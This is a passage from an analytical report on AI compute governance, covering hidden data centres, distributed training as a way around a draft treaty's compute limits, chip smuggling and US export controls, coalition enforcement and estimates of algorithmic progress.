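Koopmanschap and Barten's other evidence comes from Epoch AI, which had located data centres holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, a share that 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* dates to November 2025. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it had covered 46% of global AI computing power (90% confidence interval: 30% to 79%). The 96 sites in its database in late November had a combined capacity of 15.1 GW for computing equipment.

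This is a big improvement in a year for a research institute working mostly from public sources, but we can't tell from it how much of the rest is hidden. Epoch AI looks mainly for large sites, mostly in the United States, and says that its data leaves out many data centres below 100 MW, which could add up to a lot of computing power. Most of their owners are probably not hiding anything.

It is easier to find out who owns the chips than where they are. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to particular companies. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China as a whole and 3.36 million to "other" owners. According to its *FAQ*, these include smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which has 850 MW of data centres, as well as businesses and scientific laboratories. Investigators could identify many of these owners with some effort. Epoch AI separately estimates the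 number of chips smuggled into China.

Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million chips are truly unaccounted for, and treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest secret cluster. A million H100s in one place could perform 10^27 FLOP in a month. The bound is very loose, though, because the chips are much more likely to be spread over many owners and sites. Spreading chips out this way used to make them nearly useless for a single large training run.

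### Training on chips that are far apart

Distributed training is the main reason scattered chips now matter. In an ordinary large run, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work through different parts of the data. After every batch, they exchange corrections to all the weights to keep the copies identical. Inside a data centre this takes moments. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long it would take over an ordinary home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, each exchange would take about eight days and the run would need about 235,000 exchanges, so training would take roughly 5,000 years.

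DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, gets around this by making the exchanges much rarer. Each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps and then sends only the total change in the weights. This cuts the traffic by a factor of up to 500 with a small loss in quality. Developers can cut it further by rounding the numbers or sending only the largest changes, and can save what they leave out for a later exchange. They can also let the chips continue training while the data is in transit.

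The savings make training less efficient, because the sites' copies of the model drift apart while they work separately, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computation. If the pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as one data centre for the same result.

Memory also limits scattered training, because each site normally has to hold a whole copy of the model. Small sites can only hold fairly small models, and training a small model on enormous amounts of data is an inefficient use of computation. Developers can split one model across several sites, but then the sites have to exchange data much more often.

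Distributed models are still far behind the frontier. One of the largest is *Covenant-72B* (2026), which has 72 billion weights and was trained by volunteers over ordinary internet connections. Clark (2026) reports in *ImportAI 449* that there were about 20 participants, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Clark thought people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but that it might seem old-fashioned in 2026. Its training took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1/2,000 of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Later in 2026, Macrocosmos announced in *Orion-100B* the distributed training of a model with about 100 billion weights. That model is larger than Covenant-72B, but its training did not necessarily take more computation.

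Epoch AI found that the computation used in the largest distributed training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. At those rates, distributed training would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts it will this decade, because volunteers and small companies would struggle to collect enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

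That forecast is about volunteers, though. A rich company or a state could easily buy the chips and get good connections between its sites. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion weights in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, using about 3,000 chips and fast links, and kept more than 96% of the speed of a single site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* argues that large developers could spread frontier runs over several regions because no single place can supply enough electricity. Those data centres would be easy to see, but a developer could also choose smaller ones. Ten sites with 5,000 H100-equivalents each would all be below the size that satellites reliably pick out. Together they could do the work of an ordinary run of about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, if the loss of efficiency were similar to that for eight sites. Koopmanschap and Barten's breaking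 point therefore applies to each building, and a secret project spread over several buildings can be much larger.

### What very small sites could do

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) studied a harder case for the violator, in which every site stays below the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, has a 100-megabit-per-second internet connection and can train for about two years. He used a simulation based on published experiments to find the cheapest way to reach various amounts of computation.

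| Computation | Sites needed | Cost of hardware | Ordinary run that would give an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

These results mean that the draft treaty's ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would not stop anyone with $1.6 million and two years. Distributed training is only part of the reason, because a single legal site can already get close to the limit in that time. Finishing in six months would take about four times as much hardware, which a small company could still afford.

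Higher limits look much safer. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take thousands of secret sites and billions of dollars, and the resulting model would only be about as good as one from an ordinary run a fifth that size. Rahman thinks this measure penalizes a modest excess of training data too heavily, since developers often train small models for longer on purpose to make them cheaper to run. But at 10^26 FLOP, his simulated model gets about 50 times the ideal amount of data for its size, which no developer would choose freely.

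Rahman's figures don't support his conclusion that distributed training can exceed every existing or proposed threshold and match current frontier models. They stop at 10^26 FLOP, while two proposals set their limit at 10^27, and his largest simulated run is equivalent to about 1/45 of GPT-6 Astra's estimated training. The simulation also extrapolates far beyond the experiments behind it. Those used models with up to 16 billion weights and at most 16 copies, and Rahman applies the results to models up to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. He regards the results above 10^26 FLOP as very uncertain and those for the lower thresholds as robust, which seems right.

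Techniques for distributed training will probably improve. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, presents a version of DiLoCo that keeps working when some of the hardware fails and can mix different types of chips. This research is hard to stop because Google has good reasons to want it that are unrelated to evading rules, such as using older chips and recovering from breakdowns.

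Mueller, a sceptic, argues that AI computing is just distributed computing, and that governments could control it only by controlling all distributed computing, which is unrealistic. Ansari calls this the strongest objection in the literature, and thinks frontier training could become harder to detect within a decade. The objection is already quite strong against a limit of 10^24 FLOP, but it is much weaker against a limit of 10^26 or 10^27, because a violator would still have to buy, install and maintain a very large number of specialised chips.

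### Making scattered training harder

Rahman rated several countermeasures by how well they would work and how much they would burden people who do nothing wrong.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower internet connections | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Memory cap on unregistered sites | Medium | Medium | Low |
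| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |

Slowing the internet would make training across scattered sites far more expensive, but the public would not tolerate it. In Rahman's simulation, limiting connections to 10 megabits per second raises the cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP from $31 million to $2.8 billion. The government would have to slow everyone's connection, because a group with hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of chips at each site can easily pay for a better one.

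Watching internet traffic would be less disruptive, but it is unlikely to find much. Most traffic is encrypted, so internet providers could see only how much data moves and where it goes. Rahman estimates that each site would need less than 40 megabits per second, which an ordinary household connection can provide. The exchanges can also be infrequent. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that the sites training INTELLECT-1, an earlier distributed model, exchanged data only once every 38 minutes. It suggests that monitoring might catch a run split between several cloud companies if those companies shared information about their customers. That seems more promising than searching the whole internet, but it wouldn't detect training on privately owned chips.

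Rahman proposes a memory cap, which would also require registration for any site with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The draft treaty counts only the speed of a site's chips, and some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site can hold a large model without registering. The cap would cut the largest model that fits at an unregistered site from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. A violator would need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and reaching 10^25 FLOP would cost about 50% more. The burden would be small, since a standard AI server has only half as much memory as the cap.

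A 50% increase in cost won't deter many people who are willing to spend $31 million to break the law. The extra sites matter more, because each one is another chance to get caught. The cap doesn't help enforce the 10^24 FLOP limit, because the two sites in Rahman's cheapest example already comply with the cap.

Barnett suggests lowering the limit on unmonitored clusters if a memory cap isn't enough. This would force violators to spread across more, smaller sites, with greater losses at each step, but it would also make the search for existing chips harder and more intrusive. With a limit below eight H100s, every university department or company that owned one standard server would have to register it or move it to a monitored site.

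Scattering a project makes it harder to keep secret in one way, because it takes more people. A small, trusted team can run a single data centre, but hundreds of sites need many people to buy, install and repair the equipment. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their reports, and Rahman proposes similar rewards for reporting illegal training. In 2026, the US Senate passed a bill that would reward reports of chip smuggling. Such programmes work with existing chips, but they are much less useful against a foreign government that can threaten its own staff.

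Inspectors could follow up such reports at short notice, as the United States and Russia did at each other's nuclear sites. Even one discovered site could provide evidence about the rest. But inspectors would have to coordinate their visits to the suspected sites, since newer methods let training continue when some sites drop out.

Chip purchases are probably the best evidence of a large scattered project. Distributed training is inefficient, so it needs more chips than a single data centre would, and investigators are far more likely to notice someone spending $441 million on them than $1.6 million. A register of chips would make such purchases harder to hide, and technology for verifying a chip's location would make the sites easy to find. Most chips in use today lack this technology, and manufacturers can't add it to many of them later. Until those chips wear out, a violator could combine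 them with newer, registered ones and exceed a limit without the excess showing up in the register.

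## Can states and firms that refuse the limits be held back?

Chip registers and inspections only work where a government enforces them. A state that refuses to join an agreement will not admit inspectors, so other states have to hold it back from outside, mainly by withholding chips. The United States has been trying this with China since October 2022, when it began expanding its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment. These export controls are the main real-world test of whether withholding compute works.

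A company that refuses a limit is much easier to stop than a state, if its own government wants to stop it. Muhammad Amir, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, reports that the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026. Anthropic could comply only by disabling them for everyone. A company could escape such orders by moving abroad, but it would need chips and a host government willing to protect it.

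### What four years of chip controls have done

The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. The controls explain only part of this lead, because American companies spend so much on data centres that they would probably be ahead anyway.

The controls have also failed to keep China from using many restricted chips. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad make up almost half of China's AI compute.

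Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips in 2024 and 2025. That is about 2% of the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide. But if the smuggled chips were as fast as H100s and all in one place, they could repeat GPT-6 Astra's estimated computation in two months.

Trade records can provide some evidence of chip smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At about $34,000 a chip, roughly what one large Asian buyer paid, the $3.2 billion difference would buy some 95,000 chips. Countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, so this is weaker evidence than a seized shipment, but the gap is very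 large.

That buyer was Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China. According to Grunewald, it reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, for at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all the chips in other warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Nvidia needs several attempts to count its own chips at a customer under investigation, an outside inspector without a register will probably do no better.

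Other cases have reached the courts. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. A Bangkok firm in that case reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Running them would have taken more than 100 MW of data centre capacity, and Thailand had only a few hundred. In Singapore, the head of Aperia, an Nvidia partner, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) also traced restricted chips to purchases by universities.

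Grunewald notes that in most of these cases a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had a clear use for. A regulator could have spotted such orders without new technology. But it would also have to act on them, and the US government has been inconsistent. In December 2025 it allowed sales to China of the H200, a chip one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell line, and Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 have arrived. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes reports that officials stalled blacklisting Megaspeed for months. The Commerce Department added it and six other companies to its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, after the story became a scandal.

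The controls have also given Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that they held 41% of China's market for AI servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen to 55% from roughly 95% in 2022. The quality of their chips is harder to judge. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei phones within a year of the tighter controls, which Amir takes as proof that capability "migrated rather than disappeared". But TSMC makes most leading AI chips on more advanced 4- to 6-nanometre processes, and making phone chips is weak evidence that a factory can make large AI processors by the million. A 41% share of a market restricted by the controls also doesn't mean that Chinese firms have replaced the chips China would otherwise have imported.

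### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally use chips that it was not allowed to import. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, had held since 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Megaspeed could therefore install Nvidia servers in Southeast Asia and rent them to Alibaba. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that BIS began to map such arrangements in summer 2026, after the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model.

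The new rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (a US measure of chip speed), or roughly 760 H100s. The rule also requires licences for most chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass the chips on.

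A limit of 760 chips is strict enough to slow down a commercial rival, but it may be too generous to prevent a dangerous model, since 760 H100s can perform almost 10^25 FLOP in a year, about ten times what the draft treaty would allow. The rule adds up the chips in data centres that are linked to work as a unit, so a developer could not openly combine ten sites of 750 chips each. To enforce this, however, an official would have to find out that ten separate rental contracts belonged to one training run.

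Existing data centres have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat should work on a cloud company that wants to keep buying Nvidia's newest chips, but it is much weaker against one that has all the chips it needs.

Anonymous sources familiar with Chinese developers expect the rule to slow their releases. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites them as saying that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had hoped to release a model with about 3 trillion weights by the end of 2026, and the rule could push it into 2027. The sources may have reasons to exaggerate, and part of Z.AI's delay comes from American companies' efforts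 to stop distillation. Z.AI has also released a 750-billion-weight model that it says matches models three or four times the size, so better methods may make up for some of the lost computing power.

### Checking where exported chips are

A licence is useful only if someone can tell where the chips go afterwards. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the best method is to have chips respond to signals from servers at known locations and to physically inspect anything suspicious. It judges that this would be affordable, though not cheap, and would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs. It also warns that location checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

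The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him in private that of course they could do it. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

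Foster is a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, which would require such checks on exported chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out two weaknesses in the version a House committee passed in March. The bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, and it lets the department choose "periodic" audits in place of signals. An owner who can predict an audit can return missing chips before it takes place. CSET would also start with a flexible rule so that companies can test different methods, then let the department decide after a trial period whether to require particular ones.

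By December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. Negotiators had put it into the annual defence bill with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) describes the three as limits on exports of chips and of the machines that make them. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that the bill's text came out on 8 December and that both chambers still had to vote but were expected to pass it within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026).

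Even a perfect location check cannot recover a smuggled chip. If it shows that a thousand chips have moved from Malaysia to China, US authorities can prosecute the seller and refuse the next shipment, but the chips already in China will keep working.

### Why a delay may not be enough

Rhodium Group estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies under two policies. In the looser one, Chinese companies rent from large American cloud providers. In the stricter one, the United States stops smuggling, unregulated rental and H200 sales.

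| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

On these figures, even if strict controls caused Chinese chip production to succeed, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold, the same as under loose controls with a struggling Chinese industry. This weakens the objection, made by Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang among others, that strict controls push China to build its own chip industry faster.

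The evidence that controls can slow China down is fairly good. But preventing a country from building a dangerous system depends on the absolute number of chips it has, rather than its ratio to the American total. The United States has about 14 million leading AI chips. If Chinese companies had a seventeenth as many, they would have about 800,000. If those chips were as fast as H100s and in one place, the companies could repeat GPT-6 Astra's estimated training in a little over a month. By 2030 the American total will be much larger, so the same ratio would give Chinese companies many more chips.

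Slowing a rival also helps less if the leaders stop. If controls halve the speed of a rival that is one year behind, it falls further behind as long as the leaders carry on. If the leaders halt, it reaches their position in two years and can then pass them. Two years might be long enough for a short pause to improve safety or to negotiate. Rhodium Group describes a similar view among supporters of strict controls, who think the United States can risk slowing its own developers only if it slows China's at the same time. But the delay would be too short for a treaty that might have to last for decades.

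### A coalition without everyone

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, the group behind the draft treaty, argues that an agreement could still work if some countries stayed out. The few companies that dominate the supply of AI chips, memory and lithography machines are in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. A coalition that included these countries could refuse to sell chips or equipment to outsiders. It could also stop outsiders from renting its chips, because members would monitor everything that runs on them. Outsiders' existing chips would gradually break down or go out of date.

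The coalition would also give countries reasons to join. Members would get access to its computing clusters for beneficial uses, and poorer countries would get help paying for monitoring. Outsiders would face trade restrictions, including bans on selling their AI services to members.

The argument depends heavily on who is in the coalition. The MIRI team calls it virtually impossible for an outsider to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware if the United States, China and their close allies all take part. That seems right for now. Without China, the coalition would be enforcing a larger version of today's export controls against a country that has its own chip factories and perhaps a million or more AI chips. Most of the evidence since 2022 is about this harder case.

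Even if China joined the coalition, small leaks of chips would matter more than they do today. A hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents is close to the smallest that satellites can find, and a small state could fill one with about 2% as many chips as smugglers are thought to have moved in two years. A coalition with a chip register and location checks should lose fewer chips to smuggling than the United States has, but it would have to include or closely watch the trading countries that smuggled chips now pass through.

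Outsiders can also do their own research. The MIRI team accepts that better chips and algorithms could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage, but thinks this would take a state with little compute many years. That delay depends on outsiders having to make the discoveries themselves, and researchers who move abroad could bring the methods with them. The team would make it illegal for citizens of member states to assist banned research anywhere. It also worries that companies outside the coalition, without the costs of compliance, would undercut those inside and give them a reason to lobby their governments to leave.

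The greatest danger to the coalition is that a member comes to believe an outsider is about to build superintelligence and nobody can stop it. Obeying the agreement would then look like that member's worst option. The draft treaty would require a departing state to spend twelve months helping to neutralise its own large computing clusters. A state that leaves in order to race would have strong reasons to refuse, so the clause depends on how credibly the remaining members can threaten to enforce it.

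### What could follow a violation

Under the MIRI team's plan, the coalition could demand an inspection within 24 hours of a credible warning. If a state still appeared to be moving towards superintelligence, the response would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or disabling the hardware.

The team's own historical examples are mixed. North Korea left the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, suffered severe sanctions and built the weapons anyway. Foreign governments have repeatedly sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. The best-known attack, the Stuxnet computer worm, destroyed about a thousand uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. Sanctions and sabotage made both programmes slower and more expensive.

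The table gives a rough judgement of what each response could do against a major power such as the United States or China.

| Response | Time to take effect | What it could stop | Credible against a major power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending chip supplies | Years | Growth in computing power | Yes, since the United States already does much of this |
| Broad trade sanctions | Months to years | Little directly | Partly, since both sides would suffer |
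| Cyber sabotage | Days to months | A current training run, for a while | Yes, but success is uncertain |
| Seizing or bombing data centres | Hours to days | A current run at a known site | Hardly, because it could start a war |

The responses governments would be most willing to use are too slow to stop a training run that finishes in a few months. Even ending chip supplies could provoke retaliation. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports China's objections to the bills now before Congress, and Rhodium Group thinks fear of Chinese retaliation will probably keep the United States from committing fully to strict controls. The threat of force is much more believable against a small country without powerful allies, as Iran's experience suggests.

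Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that major powers can deter each other. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival trying to gain decisive superiority in AI would regard this as a threat to its survival and sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and if necessary by attacking data centres. Since each side knows this, neither should expect such an attempt to succeed. Hendrycks and his coauthors think this situation largely exists already, and want governments to stabilise it by making clear how they would escalate and by building large data centres away from cities.

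In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), the forecaster Peter Wildeford doubts the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Unlike a nuclear attack, a rival's AI progress is hard to see, and it has no obvious point at which it becomes intolerable. Sabotage may also fail or only delay the project, whereas nobody doubts that nuclear retaliation would be devastating. A government might therefore gamble that its rival will notice too late or be too afraid of war to act.

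Defenders of deterrence by sabotage can reply that an uncertain threat can still deter, and that a few months' delay might be enough if the saboteur can strike again. This is plausible while a dangerous project needs a data centre that costs billions of dollars and draws as much power as a city. It becomes much less plausible if the project can run at ten smaller sites or on a handful of hidden servers, or if the developers keep copies of the weights elsewhere, because an attacker then has to find every site and every copy.

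## How fast does the computing power needed for a given ability fall?

Every control described so far works better the more computing power a dangerous project needs, and that amount keeps falling. Developers find better methods and collect better data, so each year they can train an equally able model with less computation. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. We can express its speed as a yearly factor, g. If a model takes R FLOP to train today, an equally able model will take R/g FLOP a year from now. If g is 3, the computation needed falls from 10^26 FLOP to 10^24 in a little over four years. If g is 10, the same fall takes two years.

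Reproducing an existing ability is easier than reaching it first. A follower can use published methods, train on a stronger model's outputs and know that the goal is achievable. The speed of catching up matters most for enforcement, because the leading developers will usually reach a dangerous ability first and a hidden project will then try to reproduce it with less hardware. The speed of progress at the frontier helps predict how quickly the best models would improve if a treaty froze everyone's computing power.

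### Estimates from 3 to 60

The best-known estimate of g is about 3. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues published it in 2024. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. The estimate covers only pretraining and excludes the current generation of models. It also assumes that all developers' methods are equally good at any one time, which is clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimate much too high or too low, and Ho calls the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

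Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6. They first used scores on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. They then assumed that

C = k ln F + b,

where C is a model's ability, F is its training compute, k is how much ability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If a company trains several sizes of model in the same way, b is the same for all of them, and comparing them gives k. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. For a fixed C, the compute needed therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

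Because k is in the exponent, small errors in it change the result a lot. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues also left out distilled models, so their figure excludes one of a follower's biggest advantages.

In December 2025 Aaron Scher, the lead author of the draft treaty, measured more directly how fast the compute needed to catch up falls. He grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by ability and tracked the smallest amount of compute anyone had used to reach each level. That minimum fell by a median factor of 16 a year across levels. A weighted average gave a factor of about 60, but it would be about 25 without one level that had an absurd rate of 30,000. Scher's overall guess was 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2 and 200.

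One of Scher's comparisons is between two Qwen models that Alibaba released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one did better on tests and took roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, a tenth as much as the older one. That is equivalent to training compute falling by a factor of 40 a year. But the newer model also writes much longer chains of reasoning before it answers, so some of the computation has moved from training to inference.

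Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed these and other estimates in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50, though he says this could easily change.

| Estimate | Basis | Yearly fall in compute | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Models from 2012 to 2023, pretraining only | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
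| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores and three Llama families | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | Cheapest model at each level, 2023 to 2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Ho's review for Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgement, all training included | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

These estimates are not fully independent. Ho worked on three of the four, and all four rely on outsiders' guesses about how much compute companies used. Tracking the model that needs the least compute is especially sensitive to a single bad guess. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and took around a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of more than 200 million. Still, several different methods suggest that g is well above 1, and 10 seems a reasonable central figure for catching up.

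### Better data, longer post-training and inflated scores

Ho's best guess is that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 10 a year, but he finds this hard to explain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model's training would be about a million times more efficient, even though their designs are not that different.

Better training data probably explains much of the fall. Developers at first trained models on barely filtered web pages. They now select pages carefully, pay experts to write new material and have stronger models generate more, often for the tasks they most want a model to do well. In distillation, a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the performance of the larger BERT for about 3% of the training compute. Such figures overstate the saving because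 analysts usually count only the smaller model's training and leave out the larger one's.

The falling cost of matching GPT-2 gives a rough idea of how much each kind of improvement contributes. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. Nanochat, a recent open-source model, matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a post by a self-described non-expert, tentatively attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 8 to better data, 5 to better learning algorithms and 2.5 to using the hardware more efficiently. Without the cheaper hardware, the saving is about 100-fold in seven years, or a factor of slightly under 2 per year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses another measure and reports that the training needed to predict text as well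 as GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 per year. Both rates are far below a factor of 10 per year, but GPT-2 is tiny by current standards.

Which kind of data is responsible matters for enforcement. A secret project could generate training material with an open-weight model, but it would have more trouble getting the private material that leading companies pay experts to write. If the expert material accounts for much of the recent improvement, outsiders will catch up more slowly than one would estimate from the companies' own models.

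Post-training is harder to measure because companies publish very little about how much compute it takes. Ho's review cites an estimate that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved on some science and mathematics tests by as much as a 10-fold increase in training compute would have achieved. Individual techniques from before 2024 usually matched a 5- to 30-fold increase. Anthropic once informally estimated a 3-fold gain per year from post-training as a whole, but did not explain the figure. The first three estimates in the table do not fully capture these gains, but Ho's best guess of 10 is meant to include them.

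Training models for the benchmarks that analysts use has the opposite effect. It raises scores faster than usefulness, so the compute needed for a given score falls faster than the compute needed for a given ability. Ho thinks this should make us only slightly more sceptical, because models also improve at tasks nobody tested. That may be right for writing code, where companies have strong reasons to want real improvements. It is less certain for rare, dangerous abilities that few benchmarks cover.

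### Why small projects may gain less

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) present the main challenge to these estimates in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They looked for the individual inventions behind the 2024 estimate, which implied that pretraining became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

They started with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to measure its contribution. They took a small transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models), replaced its newer components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives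 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for changes they did not test, such as better data, brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. If the trend continues up to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable training run in 2023, the gap grows to about 350-fold. A better balance between model size and training data, which also helps more at larger scales, contributes a factor of 3.7, and other improvements contribute 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors come to about 3,360, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

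On this account, most of the apparent progress came from using two ideas on ever larger computers. That makes the historical rate a poor guide to how quickly a limit adopted today will weaken, because someone who already uses transformers cannot gain again by switching to them. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large transformers that use mixture-of-experts, a technique that runs only part of the model at a time. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold.

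Small projects would also benefit less than large ones. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the findings as pretraining progress of about 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier. The computing power needed to match a model that took 10^26 FLOP would fall quite quickly at first, but more slowly as the training run shrank towards one whose hardware could fit in a back room.

Ho objects that the experiments used only 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP, while the version he reviewed drew conclusions about runs of 10^23 FLOP, five orders of magnitude larger than the largest experiment. The result might itself depend on scale. He also notes that models improved a lot in the year before his review without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by bigger computers.

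The Qwen comparison supports Ho. The compute needed fell tenfold in under eight months, to just below the draft treaty's ban, and both models were far larger than those in the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues did not test data or post-training, which probably account for much of that fall. Their findings are a good reason to doubt that a frontier model will soon fit on two servers, but a weaker reason to expect a limit of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP to last.

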